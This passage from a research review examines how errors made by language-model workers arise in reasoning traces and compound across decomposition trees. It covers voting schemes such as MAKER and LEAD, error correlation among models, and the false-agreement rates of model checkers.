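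In more recent models, too, reasoning helps most with step-by-step work. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared reasoning and ordinary models from the same families on seven tests. They calculated a score by dividing the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which the text grew. Competition mathematics had the highest average score. Programming and instruction following also scored well, while tests that depend mainly on recalling knowledge scored low even when they were difficult. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separated errors that a model repeats on every attempt from errors that vary between attempts, and found that larger reasoning budgets reduced the share of errors that vary in leading models.

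A long trace also gives a model the chance to repair a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) followed errors in chains of thought. Early errors carried through to the answer 33.5% of the time. The model corrected 29.3% of them and bypassed the rest. Late errors carried through 22.5% of the time, partly because fewer steps remained to build on them. The difficulty of the task mattered more than the position of the error, so repair works least well on the hardest nodes, where it is most needed. Among late errors with three or four steps to go, 38.1% carried through on a set of hard reasoning tasks and only 4.8% on grade-school mathematics.

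Longer reasoning may make a worker more likely to lose intermediate results, because a worker that writes three lines has little to lose track of. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, asked R1 to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems and then repeat the fact. In 30% of the 50 trials, R1 never chose a fact at the start. In the others, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time, and some of the failures ended in gibberish. This evidence consists of only about five failures from one model of early 2025. The task was also unusually hard on memory because the ten problems gave R1 no reason to mention the fact again, whereas a model can restate a running total at every step.

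Reasoning sometimes helps when the material is supplied in the question. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 and V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, questions about several documents totalling around 6,000 tokens. R1 got 45.2% right and V3 got 33.8%. On programming tasks that required reading about 17,000 tokens of code, both scored 36.6%.

### Early choices that a worker does not take back

A worker that chooses a bad approach can carry out every later step perfectly and still fail. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such choices. In it, models answered questions by following links through a network of facts, one at a time. Suppose the question is which currency people use in the country where Ernest Rutherford was born. From "Rutherford", a link to the country where he worked looks more promising than a link to the village of Brightwater,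 but it leads to the British pound. The Brightwater link leads to New Zealand and the right answer.

Wang and colleagues made sure every network contained a route to the answer, and built in traps, which are links that look best at the time but lead somewhere bad. They compared four ways of choosing links. The first takes the best-looking link at each step. The second, beam search, keeps several promising routes open but still ranks them by how good each step looks. The third looks a few steps ahead before choosing. The fourth, their own method, FLARE, simulates many routes, uses the outcomes to revise its estimate of the first step, takes that step and then plans again.

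| Method | Chose the trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking link | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Looking ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Most of the failures came from a wrong first choice. When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first step, the methods they compared performed equally well, and when they forced the trap as the first step, all of the methods failed.

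They also prove that choosing by immediate appeal can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a worker scores option *a* above option *b*, but everything after *a* is worth 0 and something after *b* is worth M. The worker picks *a* and gets 0, however large M is. The proof concerns the worst case, and a similar construction can defeat a worker that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, by placing the reward one step further than it looks.

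In their title, Wang and colleagues claim more about reasoning models than their experiments support. They define reasoning as picking the option with the best immediate score, and they ran their main tests on Llama models and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. A reasoning model can try a route in its trace, find that it fails and backtrack before answering. In the paper's one relevant comparison, on simulated household tasks, an agent that chose its actions step by step succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 77.4% for an agent trained to reason by reinforcement learning and 77.8% for FLARE, which plans explicitly. On that evidence, trained reasoning is nearly as good as explicit planning, although Wang and colleagues did not report how often the trained agent fell into traps or recovered from them.

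Research on training also suggests that reasoning models choose their approach better. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies of artificial tasks in which failures of single basic skills made up a larger share of the remaining errors after reinforcement learning. This would be expected if models had become better at organizing the steps. Another study in the survey attributes the gains of reasoning models mainly to trying more varied solution paths and less to accuracy on each step.

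In puzzle experiments, Shojaee and colleagues found reasoning models that settled on a wrong answer early and kept to it. In a decomposition tree, this would do the most harm at the root, where the worker decides how to split the question. Nobody has measured how often reasoning models choose a bad split and then notice it.

### Facts that no amount of reasoning can work out

One question in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Reasoning may help even here, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it.

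In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these failures by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model, without reasoning, could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

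Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to reliably recall 26% to 34% of the facts, and reasoning cut this to 11% or 12%. Across the reasoning models, long reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they otherwise missed, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. It helped most with obscure facts. The facts all came from Wikipedia, so models may have stored far less of the specialist knowledge that some trees need.

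Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with questions that don't need working out. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% with the model's own trace. Most of the gain in single attempts therefore came from the extra computation. Blank padding had not helped GPT-3, but that model had no training in long reasoning.

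The content of the trace also matters. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after listing the kings in order. However, the model may invent facts as it reasons, and these can mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question. When every fact was right, 41.4% of final answers were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

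Obscure questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. Traces with false facts still ended in wrong answers more often, but the difference was much smaller. Part of it may be noise, since they estimated some of the rates from as few as ten traces.

A worker that lacks a fact can also say that it doesn't know. In a tree this is much better than a wrong answer, because the worker above can ask someone else. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The table gives its SimpleQA results with little or no reasoning and with a modest amount. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

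| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of attempted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 92% → 91% |

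GPT-5 improved in every respect. Gemini and Claude gave more wrong answers with reasoning, mainly because they attempted more questions. The answers they gave were about as reliable as before. The small Qwen models gave fewer wrong answers because they refused more often, not because they recalled more. Hu and colleagues describe a dispute over whether reasoning models make up more facts than ordinary ones. Judging by these figures, one reason may be that the result depends on the model and on whether you count all questions or only those it attempts.

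Once models were reasoning at all, giving them more time did not consistently improve accuracy for most of the 14 that Zhao and colleagues tested. At higher effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much but was about as accurate. Several models made more errors. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one trace, it suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong.

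Zhao and colleagues explain the limit by noting that when the question contains no clues to the answer, any information about the answer in the trace must come from the model. More computation can help the model recall what it has stored, but it cannot add what is missing. A few hundred tokens often seem to be enough for such recall. In the filler experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, recall improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse.

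A node can also contain a false statement, such as an incorrect subanswer. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 and V3 100 questions with passages that contained false information. Both models repeated the false answer 78% of the time. One passage said that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. R1 wrote in its trace that Oslo is much too far south, but in such cases it typically gave the passage's answer anyway. Reasoning therefore made the conflict visible to anyone who read the trace, but did not make false answers less frequent.

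### Misread questions and answers that go too far

No study appears to have counted misreadings with and without long reasoning, so the evidence is indirect. The closest evidence is the instruction-following test in the comparison by Wani and colleagues. It checks whether a response meets precise requirements. Reasoning models did enough better on it to justify their extra text. A worker that rereads the question while drafting an answer could well catch some misreadings. But the test had only 58 questions, and a model can fail it by breaking a requirement it understood.

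Other findings suggest that reasoning models have trouble with defective questions. According to Hu and colleagues, models often notice early that a question lacks a necessary premise, then repeatedly guess what the user meant. Such questions are likely in a tree, because the person or model that writes a subquestion can easily leave out something the next worker needs. The best response would be to send the question back, but the survey reports that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to decline, even when a question has no answer.

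R1 did well when the passage it was given was irrelevant to the question. In tests by Marjanović and colleagues, it said in 94% of these cases that it didn't know, about as often as V3. But its responses to irrelevant passages averaged 1,311 tokens, compared with 199 when the passage was relevant and correct.

There is even less evidence about whether reasoning models answer a larger question than the one asked. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models ignored instructions to answer directly, or set aside a correct answer they had been given and started reasoning again. These studies show that instructions do not always keep a worker within its task, but they concern the trace more than the answer. R1 had the opposite problem on questions about several documents, where it often failed by giving an incomplete answer. Either problem could harm a tree, since the worker above needs the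 whole subanswer and may mistake anything extra for an established result. Nobody has measured how often either problem occurs when reasoning models work inside a tree.

### Why wrong answers come with longer traces

Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's wrong answers had longer traces than its right ones on all three sets of mathematics problems they tried. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 6,023 responses from a small reasoning model and found twice as many words like "wait" and "however" in the wrong ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found the pattern outside mathematics too, testing models on stories in which they had to keep track of what each character believes. Errors clustered among the longest responses, most clearly on the most complex test.

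Wrong answers could have longer reasoning traces than right ones because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, even if the length itself does not cause errors. Suppose a worker writes 500 words of reasoning on each of 100 easy nodes and gets 90 right, then writes 3,000 words on each of 100 hard nodes and gets 30 right. Its traces average 1,125 words for right answers and about 2,690 for wrong ones, even though trace length made no difference to any answer.

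Comparing several traces for the same question removes this problem. Marjanović and colleagues collected 50 traces for each of 30 competition problems. On many, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. In multiplication, R1 was always right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong beyond twelve. Between seven and eleven digits, very long traces were right less often than traces of moderate length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) likewise found that length mattered mainly on questions a model solved only some of the time, and that accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of the correct traces. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared traces from ten models on mathematics and science and found that shorter traces for the same question were more often right.

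So the difficulty of the question is not the whole explanation. But the error may cause the extra length, rather than the length causing the error. A worker that makes a mistake gets results that don't fit and has to keep trying, while one that reasons correctly can stop. Marjanović and colleagues suggest this as one cause of R1's long failures. They also found traces in which R1 reached the right answer, wrongly rejected it and settled on another. The extra reasoning itself causes the error only in this second case.

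Researchers can only tell these apart by changing the trace and seeing what happens to the answer. When Ding and colleagues stopped their model from writing "wait" and similar words, its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter and its accuracy hardly changed. The proportion of failures that they attributed to excessive reflection or running out of space fell from 86% to 37%. Since the model failed about as often as before, other kinds of failure must have replaced these. In this small model, looping was therefore mostly a symptom of being unable to solve the problem, though it also reinforced itself. Inserting a single "wait" made another one about 100 times as likely over the next 20 tokens.

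*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* reports the best evidence of actual harm. Removing failed attempts from a trace substantially improved the accuracy of what followed, so abandoned ideas affect later reasoning. This resembles the self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment. Among several traces for the same question, picking the one with the smallest share of failed steps worked better than picking the shortest. The harm seems to come more from the content of the extra text than from its length.

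Raising the effort setting on current models gives mixed results. Wani and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V4 Pro went from high to maximum effort, it lost 1.7 percentage points (three or four answers) on a 198-question graduate-level science test but gained 2.4 on a harder and broader test. GPT-5.2 lost half a point on programming and gained 2.3 on competition mathematics. On average, extra effort does little harm, but it also does little good once a model has reasoned for long enough. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that spontaneous, unusually long reasoning traces are associated with more erratic errors, and that this effect outweighs the benefit of a larger budget.

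An unusually long trace is a reason to check the answer, but cutting it short may only produce a different wrong answer. Its length also has to be compared with that of other attempts at the same node. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models on mazes and found that trace length matched difficulty only on mazes similar to those in the models' training data. A long trace may therefore just mean that the question is unfamiliar.

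The table shows how longer reasoning changes each kind of error. All the ratings come from questions asked on their own, and nobody has measured any of these effects inside a decomposition tree.

| Kind of error | Effect of longer reasoning | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Reduced | Strong for mathematics and other step-by-step work |
| Lost intermediate results | Unknown; long traces create more chances to lose something | Weak: one small test of one 2025 model |
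| Poor choice of approach | Probably reduced, though some early mistakes persist | Moderate to weak: the most detailed study mostly used ordinary models |
| Stored facts that the model fails to recall | Reduced | Strong: several studies switched reasoning on and off in the same models |
| Facts that the model has not stored | Mostly unchanged | Moderate |
| Guessing instead of saying "I don't know" | Increased in some models and reduced in others | Strong that it varies |
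| Accepting false statements in the node | Unchanged | Weak: one pair of models and 100 questions |
| Misreading | Unknown, possibly reduced | Weak and indirect |
| Overthinking | Increased | Strong that it happens; moderate that the extra reasoning itself causes errors |
| Answering a larger question | Unknown | Almost none |

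## How errors at single nodes combine into errors of the tree

A worker that gets 99% of its nodes right can still make a tree unreliable, because the tree has many nodes and may need all of them to be right. Suppose every worker above the bottom level splits its question into four. With two levels of subquestions, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 nodes. If each node has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.99<sup>21</sup>, or 81%. A third level adds 64 nodes and lowers the chance to 43%.

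This product rule also limits how many steps a worker can complete inside one node. But each node's answer is written down separately, so someone can repeat one node without redoing the rest.

The product rule assumes that a single wrong node spoils the tree and that errors at different nodes are independent. But a tree can survive a wrong subanswer if a worker notices that it makes no sense or if the final answer hardly depends on it. Errors at different nodes may also be correlated, which makes the tree succeed more often than the rule predicts. Suppose a worker misremembers one fact in ten. If ten nodes rely on ten different facts, the tree succeeds 35% of the time, but if they all rely on the same fact, it succeeds 90% of the time. But correlated errors do more harm than independent ones when they occur across several attempts at the same node, because voting can't correct an error that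 most of the attempts share.

### Voting until one answer leads

Ought considered giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote. It is more efficient to collect answers only until one is *k* votes ahead of every other, because easy nodes then finish quickly and the extra attempts go to the disputed ones.

To find how well this works, suppose there are two candidate answers, and each attempt gives the right one with probability *p*. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead contains some number *m* of wrong votes and *m* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*<sup>m+k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>m</sup>. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is *p*<sup>m</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>m+k</sup>. The winning sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>k</sup> times as likely as its mirror image, whatever *m* is. The total chances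 of the two outcomes must have the same ratio. They also add up to 1, since the vote is certain to end eventually. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

*p*<sup>k</sup> / (*p*<sup>k</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>)

| Chance that one attempt is right | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

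Voting makes a worker more consistent, which helps on nodes it usually gets right and hurts on nodes it usually gets wrong. Even one node that the worker usually gets wrong can make voting hurt the tree as a whole. The two trees below both have 31 nodes and the same average error rate, and each gives the right answer only if every node is right.

| Tree | Average error per node | Success without voting | Success with a lead of 3 |
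|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nodes at 99% and one at 40% | 2.9% | 30% | 23% |
| 31 nodes at 97.1% | 2.9% | 40% | 99.9% |

In the first tree, voting makes the thirty good nodes almost perfect but lowers the hard node's success rate from 40% to 23%, and the tree cannot succeed more often than its worst node. Requiring a lead of ten votes lowers the hard node's success rate further, to 2%. In the second tree, every error is a slip, and voting removes nearly all of them.

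A long vote can be a sign that the worker often gets a node wrong. With a required lead of three, a node that the worker gets right 99% of the time needs about 3.1 votes on average, while the node at 40% needs about 8.1. But a node that the worker gets right only 10% of the time needs about 3.7, so votes on the worst nodes end almost as quickly as votes on the easy ones.

The formula underestimates the accuracy of voting when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a worker gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer is then four times as common as any wrong one, and requiring a lead of three votes selects it more than 90% of the time. The effect of voting on a node where accuracy is below 50% therefore depends on whether the wrong answers agree.

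### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind of voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

MAKER uses a separate node for every move. Each worker receives the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next worker. Several workers attempt each node until one answer is three votes ahead. The program also discards any response that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format and requests another, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging.

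The formula shows why a lead of three was enough. The model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini, made about one error per 1,000 moves, so its chance of getting through all the moves without voting is practically zero. A lead of two raises that chance to 35% and a lead of three to 99.9%, because each additional vote in the lead makes an error at a node about 1,000 times less likely. Even a worker that got one move in ten wrong would have a 98% chance with a lead of eight, provided its errors were independent.

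gpt-4.1-mini is not a reasoning model. When Meyerson and colleagues compared models on a sample of moves, small ordinary models had error rates similar to those of more advanced reasoning models. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest of the proprietary models for the whole job. A more expensive model would have cost more even if it had never made an error, since somebody has to pay for at least a million calls. The task gave reasoning little to do, however. Each worker had the strategy in front of it and needed to find only one move. The result shows that a tree may not need reasoning models if its nodes are this small.

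The error rate rose sharply, to around one in ten, once a response passed about 700 tokens. Length is easier to interpret here than in the long traces of wrong answers on exams, because every node required a single move and so the questions varied little in size. Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they affected how often errors fell on the same move. If errors were independent, only one or two of the million moves should have had wrong answers in both of their first two votes. Without the length limit there were many more, especially when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Red-flagging removed some of these double errors. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, so even this puzzle had a few steps that were much harder than the rest.

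Meyerson and colleagues calculated what would happen if each worker made several moves and a vote counted only when the whole sequence matched. Using *m* moves per node instead of one multiplies the cost by about 1/*p*<sup>m−1</sup>, where *p* is the success rate per move. If *p* is 99.9%, nodes of 100 moves would add about 10% to the cost, while nodes of 10,000 moves would multiply it by about 22,000. By this calculation, a more reliable worker can handle larger nodes, as long as it stays equally reliable to the end of a long response.

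MAKER's nodes form a chain, and no judgment is needed about how to split the question. Its answers are also easy to count, because it is clear whether two moves match. Workers in a tree of ordinary questions may express the same answer in different words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could decide which answers match, but that model would also make errors.

### Moves that a vote gets wrong

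As Meyerson and colleagues state, the method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that the checkers puzzle from *The Illusion of Thinking* violates this condition. In the puzzle, *n* red checkers and *n* blue ones swap ends of a board in (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the workers had a correct strategy and made one move per node, but this time they were reasoning models.

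On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time, and voting can correct errors like that. On the checkers puzzle with 12 or more checkers of each color, it got most moves right nearly every time but a few wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same trouble with 15 of each color. o4-mini also tended to repeat the same errors. In 50 attempts at each of two especially hard moves, it produced only two different answers, so the pessimistic formula with two candidates applies.

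These hard steps required only trivial reasoning. The worker usually chose the right move but copied out the new board incorrectly. o4-mini tended to omit one red checker from a long row of them, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Given the same board again, the same worker made the same mistake most of the time, though a single instance looks like a slip.

Pushkin and Abbé compared single answers, voting with a lead of three, and their own method, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD). The table gives the share of complete solutions without an error.

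| Model | Checkers of each color | Moves | Single answers | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
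| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 16-checker puzzle 96% of the time but never solved the 15-checker puzzle, which is shorter. Task length does not easily explain this difference. Most likely, the solution to the 15-checker puzzle includes a board position that GPT-5.2 usually copies wrongly, and the solution to the 16-checker puzzle does not.

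LEAD first collects several single-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model generate sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current board and some from the board one move earlier. It discards sequences that contradict the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest on the disputed move. Continuing from a board may expose a mistake in it, since a missing checker can make later moves impossible. Predicting several moves slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy but raised it on the hardest moves, where the tree had been failing.

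GPT-5.2 also did better on large boards when each call could make several moves before a fresh start than when every move had its own node. It sometimes got through a hard move if it had started a few moves earlier, on an easier board. The difficulty of a step therefore depends partly on where its node begins and ends, and dividing a question as finely as possible can create hard steps that a larger node would avoid.

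With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution under LEAD, nearly five times as many as under plain voting, and GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers used 21 times as many. LEAD also did worse than voting in one case, Qwen3 with 14 checkers. LEAD looks ahead only when the first answers disagree. If a worker gets a move wrong 95% of the time, 13 independent answers will all be wrong about half the time (0.95<sup>13</sup> = 0.51), and if they are all wrong in the same way, LEAD accepts the mistake.

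A tree can also check subanswers against each other. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, give the example of a four-step proof with a mistake in its third step. A check on a group of steps fails whenever the group includes the third, which helps locate the mistake. They work out when such checks can make up for workers that give no answer. They assume that every answer a worker gives is correct, so their theory does not cover workers that are confidently wrong, as o4-mini was on its hard moves.

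### What reasoning does to repeated errors

Steps can remain hard even for models that reason, since all the models in the LEAD experiments were reasoning models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the effect of reasoning itself using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace and are otherwise unchanged. Althoubi collected eight answers per problem in each mode, on 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems from five tests.

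When a model got a problem wrong more than once, its wrong answers were more likely to match if it had reasoned. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38% to 51%. The chance rose for both models on all five tests. Reasoning also changed which problems were left unsolved, which could have distorted the result. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The chance still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, typically by about 12 percentage points.

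But with reasoning, there were far fewer problems for voting to get wrong. The models were right less than half the time on 37% of the problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. If a tree had ten nodes as difficult as these problems, and the hard ones fell at random, the chance that it had no node the models get wrong more than half the time would be about 1% without reasoning and 23% with it.

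The two effects on the value of voting roughly cancelled out. On the mathematics problems, going from one answer to eight captured about a quarter of the possible improvement for both reasoning and ordinary models. On problems that a model usually got wrong, voting produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for ordinary ones. That difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, because there were few problems that the reasoning models usually got wrong.

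Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. For the smaller Qwen3 model, high confidence in the final answer was a sign of a correct answer when the model did not reason, but of a wrong answer when it did. A tree of reasoning models will probably have fewer hard nodes than a tree of ordinary models, but asking a reasoning model the same question again is no better at finding those nodes than asking an ordinary model again.

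### Errors that different models share

An alternative is to ask a different model. Pushkin and Abbé found some support for this, because the models they tested mostly struggled with different steps of the checkers puzzle. However, they did not test a panel of different models, and studies of other kinds of questions are less encouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On a set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second set, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong options are tempting, but a vote still gives the wrong answer when every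 model chooses the same wrong option.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure. The most accurate models, which someone would most want in a tree, are therefore the least likely to catch one another's mistakes.

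Another measure is the correlation between errors. It is 0 if one model's errors are no guide to another's and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same questions. If *n* models have an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models of the same sort could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

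Difficult sentences explain part of the correlation, but it remained high on items that people found easy. Human votes were more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison favors people, though, because their own majority choice counted as the right answer.

Choosing models from different families helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family made a bigger difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions. The correlation there was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even so, its 21 judges, some of them the same model with a different prompt, were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

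Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, much higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites from earlier research on people. The 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is calculated from the gaps between forecasts and outcomes. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they had nothing else in common.

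### When a second model approves a false answer

In a tree, one model may answer a node and another may check it. The worst outcome is *false agreement*, in which both accept something false and nobody looks further. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express its probability in terms of the two models' error rates on false claims, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between their errors:

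false agreement = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. Replacing the checker with an equally accurate one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the rate to 3.3%. A checker from the original family that accepts only 5% of false claims would lower the rate further, to 2.9%, if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

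Those two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families. They tested 15 open models on five datasets, training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one type of classifier, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another, so mixing families brought no consistent benefit. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is much more informative than checking who made the models. Gorbett and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models that had it, so their figures may not apply to reasoning workers.

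They also suggest a check that needs no answer key. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' own answers. It cannot detect the rest, in which both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

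How much a second model helps seems to depend on the kind of error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but they were unanimously wrong on six of 198 graduate-level science questions, or four excluding doubtful cases. All six were in physics or chemistry. In one, every model gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. Four models with the same tendency would make the same mistake in a tree, and the worker above might combine their per-mole figure with per-gram figures.

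Some shared errors may come from faulty test questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a science question to which all four models answered D although the answer key listed B, and it gives faulty questions as one possible explanation. Accurate models make few real errors, so faulty questions may account for a larger share of their apparent errors. That could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, though nobody has shown how much.

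A mixed panel therefore looks most useful for calculation and copying, where models tend to make errors in different places. It is less useful for conventions and beliefs that all the models could have learned from similar training data.

### Whether reasoning training makes models err together

No published study appears to isolate the effect of reasoning training on the errors that different models share. A clean test would compare models from several developers before and after that training, and check whether their errors became more alike than the rise in accuracy would predict.

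The existing studies do not isolate the effect of reasoning training on error correlation. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in a model that had already had the training, and compared it only with itself. Kohli raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 across nine models by prompting them to reason step by step, not by training them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) comes closer. It compares two Qwen judges trained by reinforcement learning that differed only in the random seed of their training. Their error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The two judges were clearly not independent, but without an untrained pair for comparison, we cannot tell whether the training made them more alike.

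Two studies looked at how reasoning affects agreement between models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models judged about 100 moral scenarios with and without reasoning. Their agreement was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement. Moral verdicts have no answer key, so the study can't show whether the models made the same errors. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) found that 34 models agreed more on radiology questions when they could look up documents and reason about them. They agreed more often on right answers, but sometimes on wrong ones too. This may be due to the documents rather than the reasoning.

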